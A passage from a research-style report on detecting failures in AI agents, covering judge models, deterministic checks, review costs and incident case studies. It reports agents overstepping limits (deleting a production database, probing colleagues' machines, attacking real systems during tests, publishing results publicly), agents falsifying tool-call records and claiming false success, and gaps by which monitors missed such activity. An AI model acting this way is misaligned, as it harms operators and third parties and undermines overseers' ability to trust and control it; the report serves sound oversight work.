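Customer service is particularly difficult because the transcript may not show whether the task succeeded. Advani studied false success, where the agent says it has finished but the database shows otherwise. Across five judge models and five prompts, no AUROC exceeded 0.65. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. They were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a better model might not be enough. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful run and one that omitted the task can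 end in the same polite hand-off.

Advani's small classifier, trained on labelled runs, caught 72% of false successes when flagging 10% of all runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the classifier depends on the vocabulary of one business, and its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.67 when Advani moved it between airline and retail conversations.

A judge can also detect a problem without alerting anyone. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its built-in judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the system's pass-or-fail gate flagged none of them. The developers had connected the gate only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard assertions, so the judge's notes went into a log. By this report's definitions, the system had a behavioural monitor but only an infrastructure trigger.

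### Deterministic checks on the refund

Dubey's alternative is to test each run with ordinary code. Applied to the refund agent, the four checks would work as follows:

- **Recompute the total.** The code adds up the invoice rows in the trace, takes 10% and compares the result with the amount in the payment call. A payment of $450 instead of $400 would fail.
- **Confirm the required calls.** The trace must contain a customer lookup, an invoice query, a payment and a confirmation.
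- **Test the shape of each result.** The invoice query should return a list of rows, each with a date and a numeric amount. A fragment of a web page in its place would fail.
- **Test for an empty ending.** The last step must be a reply to the customer. A blank message or an unanswered tool call means that the agent stopped halfway.

None of these needs healthy runs for calibration or a threshold. Dubey compared the first two with the statistical monitor on the same runs:

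| Trigger | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in these runs, so the first result may overstate how well they work. A second test applied the unchanged checks to 120 new runs on different tasks. Recomputing the total caught 54% of failures, both checks together caught 93%, and neither flagged any of the 64 healthy runs. Across the two tests, the checks raised no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 2.4%. The same checks also caught all 110 failures in runs by Llama 3.1 8B, for which the statistical monitor had needed refitting, and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs.

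The shape check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the injected context corruption, nearly always within one step. The empty-ending test caught all seven natural failures in which an agent stopped without an answer, a type of failure the statistical monitor could not detect.

When a check fails, the agent can sometimes fix the problem before it is escalated to a person. Dubey rolled 55 failed runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and told it which check had failed, without giving it the right value. This repaired 45% of them, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

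### What deterministic checks need

The checks require structured tool results, because code can add up a column of amounts but not a paragraph describing them. They also require a task whose steps someone can list. The refund agent has such a task, but an agent that researches a market has no fixed set of required calls and no total to recompute.

A rule that lists the steps too strictly brings the false alarms back. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required a fixed sequence of tool calls. It caught all 50 faults in which the agent used the wrong tool and flagged none of the scripted correct runs. But when a model drove the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed. Such a rule would also flag the refund run that used monthly statements, although the customer received the correct $400.

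Sometimes checking a single fact about the task is enough to catch a failure. Im's simplest check compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one happened. It caught all 11 runs in which human annotators confirmed that an agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The ordinary judge passed 10 or 11 of these runs, and a stronger judge passed 6. Given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

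The comparison favours the check because the check took the expected answer from the benchmark's own annotations. A real airline would first have to encode its cancellation rules. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) illustrates the limits of encoding rules with a firm that must disclose "material" conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether the firm met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement.

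Fixed rules are also poor at catching harm that nobody has described in advance. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, most of them irreversible, including some in runs that counted as solved. A simple keyword scan missed 77% of these actions. In one solved run, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment. The command was valid and the task succeeded, so recognising the harm required knowing what the directory held.

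### A monitor in four stages

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that combines code with a judge model to stop the fabrications that followed tool failures in their experiments. After an error appears in the trace, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each later step and may send the agent a correction. When the agent submits its answer, a second part of the monitor decides whether to accept it.

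An early version of the second part simply asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones. The model had no way of knowing the right answer, so it was judging how plausible the answer looked. The final version divides the question into four stages and leaves three of them to code:

1. **Grounding.** The code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool result.
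2. **Surfacing.** If the answer contains no checkable value, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. **Recomputing.** For sums, averages and counts, the code recalculates the value from the rows the agent retrieved.
4. **Drift.** Only then does a model read the answer, and it decides only whether the agent answered a different question.

The third stage runs before the first can reject anything, because a correct total often appears in no tool result. In the refund example, no row contains the number 400. The monitor might still reject the correct refund, because it could add the invoices to get $4,000 and find that $400 does not match. Kaynar and colleagues report that it did reject some correct answers derived from a total in this way. A rejection is only a request to revise, and the agent may resubmit once, which limits the damage.

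With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of faulted runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the drift stage, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points, but so did correct answers, by 5.7 points. The monitor also requires a lot of extra computation, averaging 6.4 model calls per run to review agents that took about 11 steps.

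The improvement was smallest on truncated data, where fabrication was most common. The fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the drift stage made no improvement (40.7%). The monitor starts only after an error, but truncated data arrive with a success code, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Kaynar and colleagues had in effect put an infrastructure trigger in front of a behavioural one, so the behavioural trigger also missed faults that the infrastructure trigger did not detect.

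Running the code on every answer would remove that dependence with little overhead, but it would not catch most of these fabrications, because an answer computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

### Plausible wrong values

The refund calculated from half the rows passes every test in this section because its trace contains no contradiction. Dubey concludes that no monitor can detect a well-formed wrong number from the trace alone, so the operator needs an external reference to check it against.

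A stronger judge does not make up for a lack of independent evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent and its judge will agree on a wrong answer if both rely on the same stale source, and that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the agent did not use. For example, if the database cut the invoice list at 20 rows every time, repeating the query would return the same incomplete list. A count from the accounting ledger would be independent evidence, provided the ledger did not draw on the truncated list.

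Some evidence suggests that independent access to the facts helps. Ghafouri combined the clinical judges with a rule-based checker that could consult the full medical record, and together they detected 97% of the injected errors. In Advani's data, false success made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device or account. Telecom was the only such domain and had just 15 false successes, so other differences between the tasks may explain the gap.

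For the refund agent, the customer could be the independent source. If the confirmation reads "$200, based on 20 invoices", a customer who paid 40 invoices can object, though only after the money has gone out.

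## What do incident reports show about which signals were present?

In most of the incidents below, a usable signal existed long before anyone acted on it. Sometimes it was an error that the software discarded or hid, but more often it was strange output or behaviour that no monitor checked. Users usually noticed first, or staff found the incident later in old transcripts.

Incident reports show how long failures last in a live service and who ends them, which fault-injection experiments leave out. They can't provide a detection rate, because people rarely publish reports on faults that an alarm catches within a minute. The table covers the same four questions for each incident.

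| Incident | Error signals | Behavioural signals | Who noticed | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's personal assistant, 22 incidents, April–June 2026 | Often present, but discarded, shortened or stored as data | Shallow, missing or invented messages | The owner, in about 70% of cases | 13 hours to 60 days |
| Claude's answers get worse, August–September 2025 | No early internal alarm | Odd characters, broken code, weaker answers | Users | About a month from the first bug to its fix |
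| Claude Code gets worse, March–April 2026 | None; the servers were healthy | Weaker answers, in different ways for different users | Users | About six weeks of complaints before an explanation |
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database, April 2026 | A credential error before the deletion | Use of a token from outside the task; an irreversible call | The company | Within a day, though the deletion took nine seconds |
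| Claude models reach real systems during tests, from January 2026 | None; connections succeeded that should have failed | Attacks on outside systems; doubts in the written reasoning | Anthropic, in old transcripts | About three months for the earliest of three incidents, seven for a fourth |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Blocked actions | Repeated attempts to get past limits | OpenAI, during monitored internal use | Not published |

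### Silent failures in a personal assistant

Wu's assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, can use eight model providers, and has 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Wu collected all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June that reached the live system, continued for a time while every automatic indicator stayed green, and received a full written analysis.

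The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" is a case in which an error signal existed but reached nobody. It developed in four steps:

1. A nightly job used many separate model calls to extract ideas from about 290 notes. A further call then looked for themes across the results.
2. A piece of scraped text contained a malformed character, which cut one request off partway. The software that passes requests to the model rejected it with HTTP status code 400, which means that the request is invalid.
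3. The job's logging function wrote the error message to the program's ordinary output instead of its separate error stream. The calling script treated everything on the ordinary output as ideas and stored it.
4. The last model call received error messages where it expected ideas, and it built the digest's invented analysis on them.

A trigger on error codes at step 2 would have fired before the digest went out. By step 4 the error was text in the prompt, so a trigger would have had to read the content to find it, although a search for "HTTP Error" would have been enough. Wu's most important fix was a single redirection operator that sent the log messages to the error stream.

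In another incident an alert did reach Wu but was useless. An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Daytime jobs had used up the backup model provider's free quota, but three layers of software had each shortened the error, so the alert no longer mentioned the quota. Microsoft's alert about expired keys was useful because it included the cause.

Alarms also failed during a complete breakdown. The gateway that carries the assistant's messages was down for nine hours. A quiet-hours filter suppressed two alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A second safeguard logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. (Nine hours is less than the 13 that Wu gives as the shortest silence, so the published range evidently doesn't cover every episode.)

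No component broke in the 13-hour incident. After finishing a task, the assistant wrote a note into a file whose name the system reserved for heartbeats. Any text in that file triggered an instruction for the model to answer with a short acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The gateway removed these acknowledgements from outgoing messages, so the owner received no reply to any message. Every internal check could pass, but a simple counter at the owner's end that compared messages sent with replies received would have revealed the problem almost at once.

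In the longest silent failure, a permission error stopped backups to an external drive for 60 days. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding that macOS was blocking scheduled jobs from accessing the drive. macOS had also blocked the diagnostic tools, and Wu's system had recorded their empty output as normal.

An alert meant for a person can cause a new failure if the agent also reads it. In one incident, the system saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question, and the model answered as if it were following up on the alert, giving made-up instructions to change a security setting.

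### Who noticed, and how far the figures carry

A person noticed about 70% of Wu's incidents by reading the assistant's output and finding it shallow, duplicated or missing. Detection took 10 to 100 times as long as repair. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, and this continued to find more problems than the automatic checks did. A daily review by a language model, added partway through the study, also found real problems, including a fabrication. But the review had two bugs, and it reported a truncation that had not happened.

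Wu also examined whether the existing checks could have caught the first 15 incidents. None could have done so fully, and two could have given a partial warning. The checks that Wu added afterwards would mostly or fully prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. In 12 cases, the failure involved something that no earlier check covered.

The collection includes only incidents in which the automatic indicators stayed green, which excludes anything the checks caught straight away, so the zero is less striking than it looks. The 13 of 15 is more informative. It suggests that fixed checks are good at preventing repeats, which fits their strong results on anticipated errors.

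The study also covers only one system, one operating system and one owner, who read the output unusually closely. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, the AI model that had helped build the system and also drafted the paper. No independent person repeated the classification. The study omits failures that were still hidden when it ended, so the longest silence may well exceed 60 days. The 70% figure is especially unlikely to hold for a business, whose customers may simply stop using a service that sends them thin digests.

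### When users notice first

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse or inconsistent answers. At first the complaints looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the three bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems internally.

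In *Anthropic status* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison reproduced Anthropic's dates for two bugs. One affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. The other affected some requests to two models from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and deployed fixes.

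These were infrastructure faults, but users noticed them through the content of the answers. A simple format check can find problems like the odd characters, and a user whose code is full of them can notice from a single answer. A small rise in weak answers is much harder to detect. If a bug ruins 1 in 100 otherwise good answers, a success rate of 80% falls to 79.2%. To detect that fall, an operator would need about 40,000 graded answers from before the bug and as many from after it, by the same calculation that gave 2,900 runs for a fall to 77%.

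The decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 looked similar to users, but changes to the product built around the model caused it. Anthropic writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it could immediately confirm that its API and the servers running the models were unaffected. Users still complained for six weeks before they got an explanation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

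Users' complaints were the early signal both in 2025, when the servers were at fault, and in 2026, when the cause lay elsewhere. The complaints didn't reveal which kind of cause to look for. Knowing that the servers were healthy helped Anthropic rule out one group of causes in 2026, but it couldn't show that the answers were good.

### Errors that came before risky actions

In some incidents an ordinary error preceded the dangerous behaviour, so an infrastructure trigger could have given an early warning. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and most recent backups in a single call to Railway, its cloud provider.

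AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes what came first. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing changes, when it met a credential mismatch. Instead of asking for help, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours. (The report dates the deletion to Friday 25 April, but that day was a Saturday, and Crane's post of the 25th places it on the previous afternoon.)

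Apart from a check on the deletion itself, the credential error was the last signal that could have brought in a person before the damage. Escalating it would have been reasonable because retries rarely fix credential problems. The deletion call succeeded, so error codes were no help, and an alert afterwards would not have helped much.

A behavioural trigger on irreversible actions could have paused the run at the deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database* points out that some details come from the agent's own explanation, so they should be treated with caution. PocketOS eventually recovered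 the data.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two milder cases that follow the same pattern, both involving an experimental model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one, every command the model ran was hanging. It responded with a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but that command timed out too. In the other, a resource that had been available went missing. The model began exploring its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines.

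A timeout counter would have registered the hung commands, and the missing resource may well have caused a failed lookup. Three cases are too few to show how often such errors lead to risky actions, and in most runs a hung command surely causes nothing worse than a delay. But these signals may be becoming more useful. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that were denied permission usually reported the failure honestly, so an alert added little. OpenAI writes that its earlier models also stopped and returned to the user when they hit a limit, whereas the new one often kept trying. If an agent tries to get around obstacles, a permission error is also a warning about what it may do next.

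### Reading the whole trajectory

OpenAI found that checking each action separately was not enough for this model. In one task, each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Similarly, if the refund agent may pay up to $500 without approval, it could send the same customer $400 four times, for a total of $1,600.

After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that checks runs in progress for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and then alert the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false. The monitor is therefore a behavioural trigger.

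The pause matters because some effects cannot be undone. In an earlier incident, the model was instructed to post its results only on an internal channel, but it published them in a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already used the results in their own work.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The misses included the hung-command and missing-resource cases, so the whole-trajectory monitor failed to catch two risky actions that had followed visible infrastructure trouble.

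OpenAI gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of replays. The test also favoured the safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them in response to the same incidents. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention for several weeks after limited use resumed, but that result depends partly on how well the monitor detects circumvention. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI is still adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

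### Connections that should have failed

The most serious public incidents had no error signal, because the infrastructure fault let calls succeed that should have failed. Anthropic was testing Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and that models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations.

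A monitor that counts errors would treat each successful connection as healthy. A useful check would instead have a program try to reach an outside address before the exercise and raise an alarm if it succeeds. Anthropic lists validating the internet paths, monitoring in real time and reviewing network logs more closely among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

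The incident reports show many behavioural signals. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The transcript included this conclusion, but no monitor passed it on to a person.

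People noticed the incidents very late. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, and found the three cases the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The public repository's own security systems responded fastest, removing the package after about an hour, but this didn't alert Anthropic.

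Anthropic's September 2026 assessment added a fourth incident, from January, in which the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant group, and staff found it in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent's attempt to stop is about as clear a behavioural signal as a monitor could get, but there has to be a channel to receive it.

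Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The company also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it still blamed the misconfiguration, but it also found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anyone sorting incidents by cause would have had to move these towards model failure, although the transcripts and the list of available signals had not changed.

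### Should a monitor read the agent's reasoning?

Anthropic tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. A classifier from a released model would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. But monitors that read the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

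A further experiment shows how much the agent's account can distort the evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. A monitor that saw the tool results without the agent's explanation might therefore have raised an alarm.

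Access to an agent's reasoning can still help monitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR study in which such access raised the average detection rate from 52% to 80%. Reasoning is useful when the agent states what it is doing, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it wrote openly that it was working around a restriction. It can mislead a monitor when the agent has reasoned its way to a false belief.

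Questioning the agent works only at certain points in a run. Anthropic paused copies of the Mythos 5 run at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to 88% of the answers acknowledged this possibility shortly after the model had decided to publish the package, but almost none did by the time it published.

Reminders also wore off quickly. Copies of the model stopped in 90% of cases when they had just received a message restating the limits of the task, but in only 40% when the message had come three turns earlier. The run had nearly 1,900 actions, so an automatic warning in the agent's context would have been a poor substitute for pausing it.

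### Activity that no monitor read

A monitor can't flag activity it never receives. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had left an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported monitoring more than 99.9% of its internal traffic. But the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to such tests when the models are sufficiently capable.

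A high coverage figure is reassuring only if bad runs are spread evenly. If a monitor reads 99.9% of all runs and catches 80% of the bad ones it reads, it catches almost 80% of all bad runs when they are spread evenly. With the same coverage, it catches only 40% when half of the bad runs fall in the 0.1% it doesn't read.

Outside testers have found gaps of this kind before they led to an incident. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitors. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring did not cover agents running outside Claude Code, and that a bug made it miss the calls of sub-agents, the helpers to which an agent delegates parts of its work. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new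 vulnerabilities.

Records can also omit activity they are supposed to cover. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers (the isolated environments in which the agents ran) had been reset or ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified the record of their tool calls. METR has since argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

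The missing 10% shows one way behavioural monitoring depends on infrastructure signals. A container reset leaves a gap in the trace, and a judge that reads the rest may find nothing wrong. A record of resets and early endings would at least show which traces are incomplete.

A monitor that is switched off also produces no signal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the filters on platforms that Anthropic's contractors use. The gap lasted eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and was still open when the company published its first risk report in February. The chats were not agent runs, but they illustrate the same ambiguity: when a filter raises no alerts, it may have found nothing or it may not be running. Wu found this problem on a smaller scale when a deliberate fault failed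 to set off an alarm, which revealed that 67 checks had been running empty code for months.

Even after a monitor flags a run, later filters may discard it before anyone reviews it, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They also note that many monitors read runs only after the agent has acted. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its own process. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says that its internal monitor has found cases that people would probably have missed, but that the company cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary use.

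### What an incident report should record

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) what reports on AI agents should contain. Wu would add two fields to their list: how long the incident went unnoticed, and who noticed it. Wu's reports also separate the event that triggered the failure, the design flaw that spread it and the missing check that hid it. In the Hugging Face digest, the trigger was the malformed character. Fixing only that would have let the next error enter the digest the same way.

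The other incidents suggest recording which monitors were running, what they could read, and whether the trace was complete. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a monitor missed the signal or never received it. For the half-the-rows refund, a report might contain the following:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| When the fault began | 2 March, when an update limited invoice queries to 20 rows |
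| Error signals, and where they went | None; every query returned a success code |
| Behavioural signals | The average refund fell from $400 to $300 |
| Monitors running, and what they read | Alerts on error codes in all runs; nothing read the amounts |
| Gaps in the trace | Tool results missing under the default settings |
| Who noticed, and how | A customer counted the invoices in the confirmation |
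| Time until someone noticed | Nine days |

A report should also keep the agent's explanation separate from the evidence of what it did. Anthropic's first account relied on what the models had written about being in a simulation, and the company later said it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs on that basis. The report should still include the agent's statements. It should give the time of each one because Mythos 5 gave very different answers depending on when Anthropic asked.

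## When is a signal worth a person's attention?

An alert is worth reviewing if the harm the review might prevent, multiplied by the chance that there is an error, outweighs the time the review takes. When bad runs are rare, even a trigger with a modest false-alarm rate can produce alerts that aren't worth reviewing. The value of a review also depends on the reviewer, and people who review agents' actions often approve nearly everything, including obviously dangerous commands.

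### The cost of a review and the cost of an error

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when an agent should hand a decision to a person. Suppose that the agent's decision is right with probability p, that a review costs c_r, and that an uncorrected error costs c_e. Escalating always costs c_r. Acting costs nothing if the decision is right and c_e if it is wrong, so its average cost is (1 − p) × c_e. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

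c_r < (1 − p) × c_e, or equivalently p < 1 − c_r / c_e.

For example, suppose checking a refund costs $5 (six minutes at $50 an hour) and a wrong refund costs $100. The threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 95%. If the agent is 97% likely to be right, acting costs $3 on average, which is less than the cost of a review, so the agent should act. If it is 90% likely to be right, acting costs $10 on average, so the agent should escalate.

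The same rule applies to a monitor's alerts, with precision in place of 1 − p, so alerts are worth reviewing if their precision exceeds 5%. At exactly 5%, there are 19 false alarms for every real error, and the operator breaks even. This assumes that the reviewer always finds the error and corrects it in time, which for a refund means before the money is sent.

### Ten thousand runs a day

Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 refunds a day and 1% go wrong, which makes 100 bad runs and 9,900 healthy ones. Without review, the errors cost $10,000 a day. The table applies the rates Dubey measured for a statistical monitor, an LLM judge, and a fixed check that recomputes the total.

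| Trigger | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Daily saving after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17% | 54 | 1,683 | 3.1% | −$3,300 |
| LLM judge | 54.8% | 5.2% | 55 | 515 | 9.6% | $2,600 |
| Fixed check, as measured | 60% | 0% | 60 | 0 | 100% | $5,700 |
| Fixed check, cautious estimate | 60% | 4.8% | 60 | 475 | 11% | $3,300 |

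The statistical monitor costs more than it saves, because the company spends about $8,700 on reviews to prevent $5,400 of errors. Reviewing its alerts would take 174 hours a day, which is full-time work for 22 people, compared with 57 hours a day for the judge's alerts.

The fixed check has two rows because it was tested on only 63 healthy runs. It raised no false alarms, but a check with a true false-alarm rate of 4.8% would also raise none in that many runs about 5% of the time. Combining Dubey's two tests lowers the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 2.4%, which raises the cautious estimate of precision to about 20%. To be confident that at least half of the alerts were real, the operator would need about 500 healthy runs without a false alarm.

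The table doesn't compare the triggers on equal terms, because Dubey tested the monitor and the check on the same runs but measured the judge's rates on a different set with different failures. The judge's rates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 2% to 13%, which would put its precision from 22% down to 4%, so these data can't establish that the judge clears the 5% threshold.

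The share of bad runs matters even more than these uncertainties:

| Share of runs that are bad | Monitor's precision | Judge's precision | Fixed check's precision, cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 9.6% | 11% |
| 5% | 14% | 36% | 40% |
| 10% | 26% | 54% | 58% |

If each error costs $100, the monitor breaks even when about 1.6% of runs are bad, and the judge when about 0.5% are. If the share of bad runs stays at 1%, the monitor breaks even when an error costs about $161, and the judge when it costs about $52. A monitor that loses money when errors are small refunds could therefore be worthwhile for an agent whose mistakes cost thousands of dollars. As an agent improves, the same monitor becomes less useful, because a larger share of its alerts are false.

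### Each extra alert has to pay

When a monitor produces a score, the operator chooses how high it must be to raise an alert. The average precision of all alerts is a poor guide to this choice, because the alerts added by lowering the threshold are usually less precise than the existing ones. Lowering it is worthwhile only if the additional alerts are useful enough to justify the attention they require.

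Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces most requests for a user's approval by checking risky actions before the agent carries them out. A fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower check of everything the filter had flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the full classifier would flag 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, so 17% of its flags would be correct. Sending all of the fast filter's flags to a person instead would catch about 10 more dangerous actions and add roughly 8,100 false alarms. At $5 a review, reviewing the extra alerts would be worth the money only if each missed dangerous action cost at least about $4,000. The miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so these figures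 are rough estimates.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when it applies to each action. At 0.4% per action, 33% of healthy runs with 100 checked actions will have at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent. To limit interruptions, Anthropic returns a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed. Claude Code involves the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms lead to a retry without taking up a person's time.

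### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also apply the cost rule itself and ask for help when it is unsure. This behavioural trigger needs no separate monitor, but it works only if the agent has a suitable threshold and a realistic estimate of its own accuracy.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested both in eight models from four families. The tasks came from records of real decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan. Each case included a hint about how accurate a simple prediction rule was, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

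The researchers compared cases with different accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, whose fitted escalation rates stayed above half even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's, for instance, was 91%, far above GPT-5-mini's.

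The basic prompts didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. They would still be a problem for an operator who assumed the model shared the company's priorities. If GPT-5-mini applied the same threshold to refunds, it would usually act on a decision with a 60% chance of being right, losing an average of $40 to avoid a $5 review.

The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). An overconfident agent in effect uses a lower threshold than the operator intended. If it overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points, a threshold of 95% becomes 85%.

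An accurate average can also hide large errors. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Telling a model the costs helped most when it also reasoned at length. The table shows how often two models made the better choice when an error cost four times as much as a review, which puts the threshold at 75%:

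| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of a review. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, even on a task outside its training data. When the hint was missing, however, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the same cost ratio of four it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases.

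The training therefore taught the model how to calculate when to escalate, but not how to judge its own accuracy. A refund agent gets no reliable estimate of its accuracy on a particular claim, so someone would have to supply one, perhaps from past results on similar claims. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses an agent that updates its estimated chance of success as it works, and likewise finds that the method depends on how well calibrated that estimate is.

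### Do agents ask often enough?

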